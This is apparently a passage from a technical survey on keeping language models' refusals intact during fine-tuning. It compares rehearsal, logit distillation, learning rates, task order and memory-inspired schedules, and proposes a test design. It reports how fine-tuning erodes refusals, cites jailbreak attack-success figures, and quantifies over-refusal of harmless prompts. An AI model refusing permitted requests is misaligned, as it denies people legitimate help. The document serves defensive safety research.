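A developer can also protect refusals without any safety examples. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and number of batches per weight update. When they fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the best settings lowered the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%, about the same as ordinary rehearsal (4.81%). On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, the best settings lowered it from 18.46% to 8.08%, compared with 9.81% for rehearsal.

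Models whose parameters had moved further from their starting values tended to comply with more harmful requests, as the curvature approximation suggests. The figures above come from searching the responses for stock refusal phrases, which is a crude test. When a judge model scored responses to a set of jailbreak prompts, the best settings lowered the attack success rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Gentler training also lowered the model's score on complex harmless prompts, from 80.5% to 74.8%.

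Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 greatly increased the damage to refusals in most of their comparisons, but usually improved accuracy on the new task. Kim and colleagues made up for slower learning at a low rate by training for more passes over the data, which takes more compute. The learning rate also affects how much damage rehearsal has to repair, so a rehearsal schedule that helps at a high rate may make no difference at a low one.

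Kim and colleagues' own method averages the parameters during training:

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ.

With η = 0.25, averaging at every step gave an attack success rate of 2.70% on Dolly, compared with 12.12% for averaging every five steps and 12.69% for every ten. These results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, because averaging every tenth step also means doing a tenth as much of it. It is also unclear why the method works. Under its formula, the starting parameters would have a weight of less than one-millionth after ten steps, far too little to hold the model near them.

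### Training on supplied answers or on the original model's scores

The same rehearsal examples can have very different effects depending on the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this in experiments with three tasks in a row. They shuffled 500 rehearsal examples into each task, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.

Their loss has three parts:

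L = L_task + βL_answers + αL_logits.

L_answers is the usual supervised loss on the supplied refusal or helpful answer. L_logits is the mean squared difference between the current and original models' logits for the same text. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Training with L_logits is called logit distillation. The researchers could use either loss, both or neither by setting α and β to 0 or 1.

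Suppose the original model gives a logit of 2 to a token that begins a refusal and 1 to a token that begins a compliant answer. If these were the only possible tokens, it would refuse 73% of the time. The supervised loss keeps pushing the refusal rate towards 100%. The distillation loss is zero as long as the logits stay at 2 and 1, so it pulls the model back towards refusing 73% of the time.

The table averages the results over three of the six task orders. The over-refusal rates are for the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

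| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, supplied answers lowered attack success by 51.1 points from the original model but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Distillation changed attack success by only 5.4 points and over-refusal by 5.1. It prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning, but it also preserved the original models' faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones.

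Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench was already so high that supplied answers could not raise it much. The effect is clearer on XSTest, where supplied answers raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%. Using both losses brought this down to 10.5% while keeping attack success almost as low. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without rehearsal, so they did not reflect these differences.

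The extra training steps do not explain the protection. In a control run that kept the same rehearsal examples in the batches but excluded their loss, Mistral's attack success rate was 71.2%, close to the rate after training on tasks alone.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly. These are weak examples by Zhang and colleagues' criterion, yet they almost eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral. Difficulty may matter less with 500 examples per task than with the roughly 100 that Zhang and colleagues used.

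The ratio of harmful to harmless requests among the 500 examples also mattered. In two task orders, the researchers trained Mistral with both losses and equal numbers of each type of request. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 11 and 15 points lower than with the original mix, but attack success was about 6 points higher in one order and 1 point higher in the other.

Distillation and training on supplied answers may also need different schedules. At the start of the first task, the model's logits still match the stored ones, so the distillation loss is zero and has no effect. A run that put all its distillation examples first would waste them, but supplied answers could still strengthen refusals at that point.

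### Task order and the final task

Without rehearsal, Mistral's final attack success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% across the six task orders, and much of the difference depended on which task came last. The rate averaged 75.4% for Mistral and 47.7% for Llama when science questions came last, compared with 62.5% and 22.1% when code came last.

The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first. In one task order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during training on code completion, so one harmless task can partly reverse the damage from another.

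With rehearsal using both losses, the final rates ranged only from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama. Ordinary shuffling almost removed a large effect of order, which is some of the best evidence for the sceptic. Mistral's over-refusal still ranged from 56.0% to 67.8%, but it varied almost as much between runs with the same task order and different random seeds.

### When the original model is already safe

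Distillation gave much lower attack success rates in a study that started from a safer model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled them. It then fine-tuned that model on an ordinary task, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. The distillation loss compared the model being fine-tuned with the safe version from the first step.

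After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 66.0% without protection and 0.5% with distillation, while accuracy on mathematics was 24.8% without protection and 22.0% with distillation. Mistral's attack success rate with distillation was higher, at 46.7%. This makes sense because distillation trains a model to imitate its earlier version, and Mistral's complied with half of the harmful requests.

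Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal in runs where a tenth of the task data was harmful. When the task was mathematics, distillation lowered attack success from 76.7% to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% without protection. Some of this over-refusal may come from the earlier safety training, which distillation preserves. In the same setting, cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

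### Comparing these effects with timing

The largest effects here are on refusals, while most evidence on timing comes from ordinary tasks. We can't compare Mistral's 51.1-point drop in attack success with the 1.6-point advantage in task accuracy that *FOREVER* found for expanding gaps, because the two metrics measure different things.

Comparing timing with other choices is more useful within one experiment. In the *FOREVER* and MSSR experiments on ordinary tasks, timing seemed to matter about as much as other details of replay, but no experiment has made this comparison for refusals.

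The amount and content of safety examples and the learning rate all have large measured effects on refusals, and rehearsing poor examples can leave a model less safe than not rehearsing. A developer should get these right before working on a schedule.

### Why shuffling does not settle the question

None of these experiments compared two schedules for the same safety examples, so they can't show that timing is irrelevant. Shuffling would do well even if timing mattered a great deal, because it spreads the examples out and continues rehearsal until close to the end of the run, both of which should help according to the hypotheses about spacing and interference.

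Most studies that vary timing or order address other questions. Sam and colleagues varied when safety data began during pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares random order with easy-to-hard order, but in preference training on safety data. Huang and colleagues' experiments with Lisa changed both the amount and the timing of safety training.

Scheduling can help most when safety examples are scarce. With 100 random examples, Pham and colleagues' model still complied with 38.7% of the harmful requests. They used batches of 128, so one pass through the data took about 157 steps, and roughly half of the batches would have contained no safety examples. By chance, the model could therefore have trained for long stretches without rehearsal.

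Over-refusal is a reason to want more protection from fewer refusal examples. Zhang and colleagues found that over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell. If better timing let a developer get the same protection from 50 refusal examples as from 500 shuffled ones, the model might stay more helpful.

A schedule that makes refusals stronger could also make the model refuse more harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off with content. Training on the hardest prompts lowered attack success but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts with suspicious wording restored much of the lost helpfulness but raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. A better schedule would have to lower attack success without raising over-refusal, because otherwise the developer could get the same result by adding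 more refusals to the training data.

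## Where the analogy with human memory fails

The case for borrowing schedules from research on human memory is an argument by analogy. For spacing, it goes like this:

1. People and neural networks both lose earlier learning when they learn something new.
2. Spacing out study protects people's memories.
3. Whatever makes spacing protect people is also present in neural networks.
4. So spacing out safety examples will protect safety behavior.

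There is good evidence for the first two statements, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Sleep protects people's memories, for example, but switching a computer off overnight doesn't protect a model's, because nothing happens to the model while the computer is off. The argument for spacing therefore depends on the claim that spacing helps people and networks for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two rules from the philosopher Mary Hesse with the same requirement. The known similarities between two systems must be causally connected to the feature in question, and the systems must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so on Hesse's view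 the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. Forgetting through interference does not satisfy Hesse's rules by itself, because the one-parameter memory model forgets this way but gains nothing from spacing at a fixed retention interval.

Hesse's rules may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Human memory and fine-tuning have fewer known similarities, and several of their differences are directly relevant to why spacing might work.

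### Time passes only during training

People forget between study sessions, but a model forgets only through further training. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), researchers trained a language model on new sentences one to three times, then kept training it on other sentences and tested its memory of the original ones at regular intervals. They measured the retention interval by the amount of training rather than in hours or days.

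Model parameters do not become noisier with age, which weakens the stronger version of the spacing hypothesis, that spacing makes refusals more durable. In Barman and colleagues' simulated memory store, for instance, spacing helped because noise increased with an entry's age. The difference also weakens the case for copying expanding gaps from flashcard programs, because developers don't know how many training steps correspond to a day. It does not affect the interference hypothesis.

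### Sleep and sleep-like replay

The brain keeps processing memories after study. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* summarizes evidence that non-REM sleep helps consolidate new memories. Standard fine-tuning has no such process. If gaps help people because they allow time for consolidation, its absence in fine-tuning again weakens the claim that spacing makes refusals more durable.

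Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, added an artificial sleep phase after each task in a sequence. It works like this:

1. The program temporarily changes the network's units so that each one either fires or stays silent.
2. It feeds in random noise instead of stored images. Each pixel lights up more often if it was brighter on average in past training.
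3. It strengthens a connection when the units on both sides fire, and weakens it when the receiving unit fires but the sending unit does not.
4. It then returns the network to normal for testing or more training.

The table gives average accuracy on three sequences of five tasks, each with two classes of images. The rehearsal runs stored 0.75% of the old data.

| Training | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
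|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| With sleep phases | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| With rehearsal | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| With rehearsal and sleep phases | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| All tasks at once | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

Sleep phases recovered part of what the networks had lost. On these three sequences, adding sleep phases to rehearsal also worked better than rehearsal alone, but on two other tests it made almost no difference to average accuracy.

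In a very small network, sleep left the connections to the old task's output units unchanged but weakened the new task's units' response to old images, so the network gave the old answers again. This fits McGeoch's idea of response competition. It also suggests that weakening whatever makes a model comply could bring back refusals without safety examples. But the networks studied were small image classifiers, and it is unclear what kind of noise would make a language model replay its refusals rather than something else.

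Ordinary rehearsal may already provide some of the benefits of sleep. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers originally thought of interleaved training as approximating how the sleeping brain reactivates competing memories. That supports mixing safety examples into task training, but gives no reason to prefer one gap between rehearsals over another.

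*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical change, a model whose parts update at different rates. During sleep, the program unlocks new parameters in a slower part and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned. The model then generates its own practice data and trains on them with reinforcement learning, a stage called dreaming. Such a model has the slower store that ordinary networks lack, so it might benefit from a gap long enough for new learning to move there. Behrouz and colleagues tested it on learning facts and other ordinary tasks, not on refusals.

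*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses "sleep" to mean making several extra passes over a long prompt before discarding part of it. These passes change a temporary memory of the prompt, not what the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Shuffled data already have gaps

Many psychology experiments compare spaced practice with massed practice, but massed practice hardly occurs in an ordinary fine-tuning run, because shuffling already spaces out the safety examples and interleaves them with task examples. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps makes ten passes through its data and reshuffles it for each pass. Each pass takes 100 steps, so the gap between consecutive exposures to the same safety example averages 100 steps and can be anything from 1 to 199.

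Cepeda and colleagues found that people's scores rise steeply as the gap between study sessions grows from zero, then decline slowly. If networks followed the same curve, avoiding massed practice, as shuffling does, could provide most of the benefit. This weakens the hypothesis that expanding gaps or another special schedule will do much better than shuffling.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, compared shuffling, which samples training examples uniformly, with other ways of choosing them. They fine-tuned two image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs. One method, based on spaced repetition, favored images that the network tended to forget. At its strongest setting, it was 28 times as likely to pick the most easily forgotten images as the least easily forgotten. In 48 comparisons, no alternative was reliably better than shuffling. However, with three runs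 per method, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more.

Forgetting may have been too easily reversed for extra review to matter. Among images that the network forgot at least once, the chance of losing one on each pass was 2 to 5%, while the chance of relearning a lost one was 47 to 70%, so a lost image typically came back within about two passes. Fewer than 1% of images followed the usual forgetting curve, in which the network learns something and then steadily loses it. This is a problem for methods such as MSSR that estimate a smooth decline for each example, although average performance can still fall smoothly when performance on individual examples does not.

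These images stayed in the training data throughout, so the result applies best to a run that already includes rehearsal. A model fine-tuned without safety examples doesn't get regular chances to relearn refusals. The experiment varied the frequency of images more than the gaps between them, and it measured accuracy on new images rather than safety.

### Equal exposures have unequal effects

A psychologist can give people equal study time in every session, but in fine-tuning, two exposures to the same example can have very different effects, partly because the learning rate changes.

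*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured retention in pretraining. After a run with shuffled data, the researchers calculated the final model's loss on every batch it had trained on, in order. Equal retention would have produced a flat curve. In one 610-million-parameter model, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the final model had the lowest loss on batches from before the drop. The researchers then retrained the model several times, each time placing the same amount of code-rich data in a different tenth of the run. The best position was also before the drop, where the curve was lowest.

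The size of an update was only part of the explanation. An early update can remain in the final parameters but lose much of its effect, because the parameters have changed since it was calculated. The model can therefore forget without the update decaying, even when the kind of data never changes.

*The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) also identifies the falling learning rate as perhaps the main influence on how well a model remembers a batch. The paper introduces an optimizer that keeps a much longer running average of past gradients than AdamW. After the model trained on a batch, its loss on that batch soon rose again with AdamW but kept falling for many steps with AdEMAMix. This resembles a memory that strengthens after study, but it happens only while training continues.

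These results weaken the hypothesis that rehearsal should continue to the end of fine-tuning, at least when the learning rate is close to zero by then. They also make human experiments on the gaps between study sessions a poor guide, because moving a safety example changes the size of its update as well as its timing. Both papers studied pretraining on ordinary text, which takes much longer than most fine-tuning runs.

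### Learning without recall

People learn by trying to remember. In 2006, Roediger and Karpicke found that people who took memory tests on a text remembered more of it in the long term than people who reread it, an example of the testing effect. Supervised fine-tuning has no obvious counterpart to trying to remember, which weakens Landauer and Bjork's case for expanding the gaps between rehearsals when it is applied to fine-tuning.

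Reinforcement learning is closer to human recall than supervised training is, because the model must produce its own answer before it receives a reward. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability p, and gets a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The average update towards refusal is then proportional to p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p in supervised training.

| Probability of refusal | Push in supervised training | Average push in reinforcement learning |
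|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A supervised update strengthens refusal most when the model has almost stopped refusing, whereas a reinforcement learning update strengthens it most when the model still refuses about half the time, because a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward. A developer who rehearses with reinforcement learning so has a reason not to wait too long, much as study-phase retrieval theory predicts for people. But this calculation covers only the size of one update, not how long the refusal will last afterwards.

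### A general disposition, tested by adversaries

Most spacing experiments use separate items, and reviewing the pair "knee–bone" does little for someone's memory of an unrelated pair. In safety fine-tuning, however, refusals are meant to carry over to new requests.

For example, suppose that each refusal in the training data adds 1 to the model's tendency to refuse that same request, 0.5 to its tendency to refuse any other harmful request, and 0.2 to its tendency to refuse a harmless look-alike. After training on 20 different refusals, the tendency to refuse has risen by 10.5 for a request in the training set, 10 for a new harmful request, and 4 for a harmless look-alike. The training request's own example contributed only 1 of the 10.5, so it hardly matters when that example last appeared. The increase for harmless look-alikes shows how rehearsal can cause over-refusal.

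This weakens any version of the spacing hypothesis that schedules each example separately, as flashcard methods do. If refusals strengthen one another this much, the relevant gap is the time since the model last trained on any similar request. The hypothesis about pairing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes is unaffected, since the model still needs to learn where refusal should stop.

People who attack language models also search for the wording most likely to make the model fail, which nobody does to participants in a memory experiment. If a model refuses each attempt 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Halving the model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that chance only to 39%.

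The human research behind all the scheduling hypotheses measured average performance, which makes the hypotheses weaker as predictions about security. A schedule could improve refusals on standard requests and still leave a weakness that an attacker can find. In Sam and colleagues' pretraining experiment, for instance, starting safety training earlier or later made no clear difference to how well models resisted optimized jailbreak text under ordinary sampling.

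### Memory within a prompt is something else

Some studies that compare language models with human memory test what a model can recall from its prompt. Their results can lead to wrong conclusions about fine-tuning.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists in which each of 46 categories, such as "visual art", repeatedly received a new value. They asked the models for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, the models were right about 94% of the time on both questions. With 300 values, they were right 25% of the time on average for the first value and 3% for the latest.

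Every model scored worse overall for the latest values than for the first, so earlier material interfered with later material more than the reverse. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, though it depends on the procedure. Of the models' errors on the latest value, 56% were older values from the same category. Some individual scores look odd, such as a small Llama model that scored 0% on first values with three values per category and 76% with 300, but the average difference is large. Wang and Sun (2025) had already found in *Unable to Forget* that recall of the latest value steadily worsens as older values accumulate, and that telling models to ignore the older ones helps little.

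Chattaraj and Raj explicitly distinguish interference within a prompt from forgetting caused by training. *When Context Changes* (2026) points out that a prompt leaves both the old and the new statement visible to the model. Training instead changes the parameters that earlier training set, and experiments on training order mostly find that recent material has more influence. A model can therefore favor early information in its prompt and late information in its training, so the result for prompts doesn't support putting all the safety examples first in fine-tuning.

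A result that matches human memory may still have a different cause. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave GPT-J, an open language model, a list of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and then repeated the list. The model recalled the facts better when filler text separated the two copies than when the second immediately followed the first. Recency might explain this apparent spacing effect, because the delayed second copy was also closer to the question.

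Janik attributes most of the human-like patterns to the training data, suggesting that people write in ways that suit their memories and that the model learned this from their texts. The model has access to the whole prompt at once, so no time passes for it as it reads. If Janik is right, the result reflects how people write and is not evidence about how to space training steps. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a stricter test of whether a model reproduces a human pattern in a form that fits existing theories of memory.

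### Borrowing a schedule without borrowing the mechanism

Defenders of the analogy can accept all these differences, because a schedule inspired by human memory may work for reasons unrelated to how human memory works. Lu and colleagues, who developed MSSR, call the forgetting curve "heuristic inspiration rather than a literal cognitive model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between using an analogy to discover a hypothesis and using it to justify one. Franklin, for example, used the comparison between lightning and electricity to propose an experiment.

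This is a good defense of trying such schedules, but anyone who uses it can no longer claim that success in people is evidence of success in networks. Lu and colleagues still partly rely on that claim when they criticize other replay methods for lacking a basis in theories of human memory, which would be a weakness only if those theories applied to networks. If the analogy is just a source of ideas, an expanding schedule has to be judged by the same tests as schedules from any other source, including Klasson and colleagues' search program.

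A stronger defense of the analogy would identify a cause that people and networks could share. Sun and colleagues compare spacing to an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined predictions are often better than those of any one member. When exposures are far apart, each one updates a network that has changed since the last. The final network might then combine what it learned in several states. This would require other training between exposures, but not sleep or the passage of time. Sun and colleagues varied how far a teacher network was ahead of its student, so their experiments do not show that this happens when safety examples are spaced out.

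A whole field that relies on an analogy for ideas may also end up collecting mainly the kind of data the analogy suggests. Researchers who start from flashcards will naturally compare expanding gaps between rehearsals with equal ones. They may overlook schedules with no human counterpart, such as rehearsing more when the learning rate is high.

### A run paused for a month

Suppose a developer stops a fine-tuning run at step 500 of 1,000, just after a block of safety examples. The program saves the parameters, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the order of the remaining data. A month later, the developer resumes the run. Apart from possible rounding differences between machines, the final model is the same as if the run had never stopped.

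A student who took a month off halfway through a course would forget some of the first half, but might remember the material longer after reviewing it. Pausing a fine-tuning run for a month can't make its refusals more durable, because the run ends with the same parameters as an otherwise identical run without the pause. The passage of time therefore can't be what makes spacing work in networks.

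The pause could matter if the program saved only the parameters. Apart from weight decay, AdamW changes each parameter by ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradients and v is a running average of their squares, both corrected for starting at zero. On the first step after a restart, each average reflects only one gradient, so m/√v is 1 or −1. In an uninterrupted run, positive and negative gradients partly cancel in m, so for a parameter whose gradients are pure noise, the size of m/√v is typically about 0.23 at a common setting.

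The first step after the restart would therefore move such a parameter more than four times as far as usual. If the learning rate had been falling linearly to zero and also restarted at its peak, the step would be almost nine times the usual size. A warm-up would make the step smaller. If the model refused less after the pause, the restart would be a more likely cause than the month that had passed.

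If the developer used the month to train the model on other tasks, it would be a real gap, because that training would cause interference. If the developer ran a sleep phase like the one Tadros and colleagues designed, the model could change without new examples, and a longer break might make a difference.

A model can also become less secure over a month without forgetting anything. Even if its parameters stay the same, attackers may discover new jailbreaks in that time, so its attack success rate could be higher on an up-to-date test.

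## How to test a rehearsal schedule

No published experiment appears to have compared schedules for rehearsing the same safety examples within a fine-tuning run while keeping the number of exposures fixed, though a few studies come close.

### The nearest studies

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tried to compare four ways of ordering training examples: helpful answers first, refusals first, alternating and random. They fine-tuned five models on helpful answers mixed with 5%, 10% or 20% refusals, and scored each model by the share of harmful prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. Random order scored highest in 4 of the 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. But the training program reshuffled the examples by default, so the models may never have seen them in the intended order, and the result is not evidence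 for or against timing.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, held the amount of safety text fixed and varied its order, but at the end of pretraining. They trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of web text, one with the safety text first and the other with it last. Both versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same preference training, which did not target safety. During preference training, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by an average of 21 percentage points in the version trained on safety text last, and by 36 in the other. This supports a recency effect, but the safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and criticism of them, not rehearsal examples in a fine-tuning run.

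*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two orders of whole training stages. Models trained first to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions they could not answer lost much more general ability than models trained in the reverse order. The experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues changed both the amount and the timing of safety training.

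### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the schedule that each hypothesis predicts will work best in the running example, assuming a constant learning rate. The last column is for a test after a second fine-tuning run, which uses harmless data and no rehearsal.

| Hypothesis | Best at the final checkpoint | Best after further harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | All last | All last, with a smaller lead |
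| Spacing with consolidation | All last | Ten blocks or expanding gaps |
| Early density | Expanding gaps | Expanding gaps |
| Interleaving | Even mixing | Even mixing |
| Timing makes no difference | No winner | No winner |

Recency and consolidation predict the same result at the final checkpoint, because a model could benefit from both, so only the second test can distinguish them. Mixing safety examples evenly through training leaves almost no gap between them, so a theory that requires a gap does not favor even mixing. The interleaving hypothesis mainly predicts fewer refusals of harmless requests, and only if the safety data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

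### Choosing how many safety examples to use

The 1,600 safety examples in the running example may be too many to reveal differences between schedules, because every schedule could bring the attack success rate close to zero. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reduced Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0% with 500 rehearsal examples per task. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports rates of nearly 0% after adding 2,483 safety examples to school mathematics data.

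Pham and colleagues found attack success rates of 27% to 14% with 150 to 250 random safety examples among 20,000, or about 1% of the data. In the running example, 1% is 320 examples, which fill exactly ten batches. The "all first" schedule then puts these batches in the first ten steps, and "ten blocks" puts one in every hundred steps. The right number of examples depends on the model, so the experimenter should first try several numbers with ordinary shuffling and choose one that leaves an attack success rate near 20%.

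### Making the runs comparable

Every run should use the same safety examples the same number of times. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen safety examples gave very inconsistent results, so a new random draw for each schedule could create differences unrelated to timing. The task examples should also stay in the same order. To avoid the problem that Zbib and colleagues had, the experimenter can turn off automatic shuffling and record which examples the program uses at each step. Some programs also group examples of similar length, which could gather short refusals into unplanned blocks.

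Two schedules can use the same number of safety examples but give them different total weight in the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the rehearsal loss in each batch separately from the task loss, so one rehearsal example in a batch had as much weight as five would have had together. This was reasonable in their study because they shuffled the data in every rehearsal run. But in a comparison of schedules, even mixing would put one safety example in each of 320 batches, while "ten blocks" would fill ten batches with safety examples. Separate averaging would then give the safety loss 32 times as much total weight under even mixing. Averaging the loss within each example, and then over all 32 examples in the batch, gives each example the same weight under every schedule.

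The learning rate causes a similar problem. If it falls linearly to zero, ten safety batches at the start get about 200 times as much summed learning rate as ten at the end. The experiment therefore needs two versions:

- **The usual falling rate.** This shows which schedule works best in an ordinary run, whatever the reason.
- **A constant rate.** This gives every safety example the same summed learning rate, so differences in strength cannot explain the result.

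Weighting the loss more heavily on late examples would be a less exact solution, because AdamW partly cancels changes in gradient size. Other settings, such as batch size, must also match across the schedules being compared. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), raising the batch size from 16 to 128 lowered a Llama 2 model's share of highly harmful responses from 23.6% to 16.1%, with the same data and learning rate.

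A third version removes the advantage of recency. It keeps the learning rate constant and places the last safety batch at step 950 in every schedule. The 50 steps of task training that follow serve as the fixed retention interval that psychologists use. Only the other nine batches move. "All last" would fill steps 941 to 950, while "all first" would fill steps 1 to 9 and step 950. If "ten blocks" then beats "all last", recency cannot be the reason. The shared batch could restore refusals equally well in all the models, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to do so. Any difference between schedules would then appear only after further training.

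Finally, a model may keep its refusals because it has learned less of the new task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing models at the same task loss. If the schedules end at different task losses, the experimenter can add or remove a few task steps until the losses match, without changing the safety examples.

### What to measure

The experimenter should measure attack success and over-refusal together at many checkpoints, including just before and just after safety batches, because both may swing widely under a block schedule.

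Zbib and colleagues suggest a useful rule for choosing between models. One model is better than another if it does at least as well on both harmful and harmless prompts and better on one of them.

Counting refusals is not enough to measure attack success. Human reviewers checked 44 responses in which Zbib and colleagues' models had not effectively refused a harmful prompt, and judged only 25 to be harmful. Others were confused answers, partial refusals or safe redirections. Automatic judges also make mistakes. The main one in that study agreed with the final human labels on refusal 88.7% of the time. If a judge is wrong 11% of the time on both harmful and safe responses, a true difference of 10 points between schedules will look like 7.8 points.

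To measure durability, the experimenter fine-tunes a copy of each final model on the same harmless data, in the same order and without safety examples, and tests it at several points along the way. Lu and colleagues measure what they call refusal erosion:

E = R(before) − R(after),

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. This separates how much a model refused at the start from how much it lost. In their main experiment, a model that had just trained on safety text and one that had just trained on web text behaved almost identically after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered their refusals by 24.0 and 32.2 points.

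A method that scores higher on the current skill can also cause more forgetting. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) compared ways of choosing training examples for a sequence of skills. Choosing examples with large gradients gave a better score on the current skill than choosing at random (62.4 against 58.2), but the model then forgot about twice as much. The paper gives few details of its model and data, so this is weak evidence.

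A harder test of durability would weaken the model's safety behavior more than once. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) alternates 2,000-step sessions on biased data with sessions of safety fine-tuning, to test whether the biased data lose their influence over time. Replacing the biased data with harmless data could show whether some rehearsal schedules make safety behavior easier to restore in each later round.

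### How many prompts and runs

Suppose two schedules each have an attack success rate near 20%, and the experimenter tests each on 240 different prompts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between them, is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 240) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a real difference four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 10 percentage points here. The experiment would usually detect a difference between 20% and 30%, but would usually miss one between 20% and 25%.

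Giving both models the same prompts helps, because some prompts are easy to refuse and others are hard for any model. What matters then is how often the models disagree. If the first model alone complies with a share b of the prompts, and the second alone with a share c, the difference in attack success is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n),

where n is the number of prompts. Two unrelated models with rates of 20% would disagree on 32% of prompts, which gives the same 3.7 points as before. If they disagree on only 12%, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. McNemar's test, which compares b with c, is the standard significance test for such pairs.

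Testing on more prompts cannot show whether a result would hold after retraining. The random seed determines details such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data, so each seed produces a somewhat different model. Across three seeds, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found standard deviations in attack success of 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and method. The table was calculated using a standard deviation of 2.5 points and an assumed disagreement between the models on 12% of shared prompts.

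| Design | Standard error | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 240 different prompts per schedule, ignoring seeds | 3.7 points | 10 points |
| 240 shared prompts, ignoring seeds | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 240 shared prompts, one run per schedule | 4.2 points | 12 points |
| 240 shared prompts, five runs per schedule | 2.7 points | 8 points |
| 1,254 shared prompts, five runs per schedule | 1.9 points | 5 points |

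The last row uses as many harmful prompts as Zbib and colleagues did. The rows that include seeds are approximate and probably somewhat pessimistic, because disagreement between two models already includes some variation between seeds.

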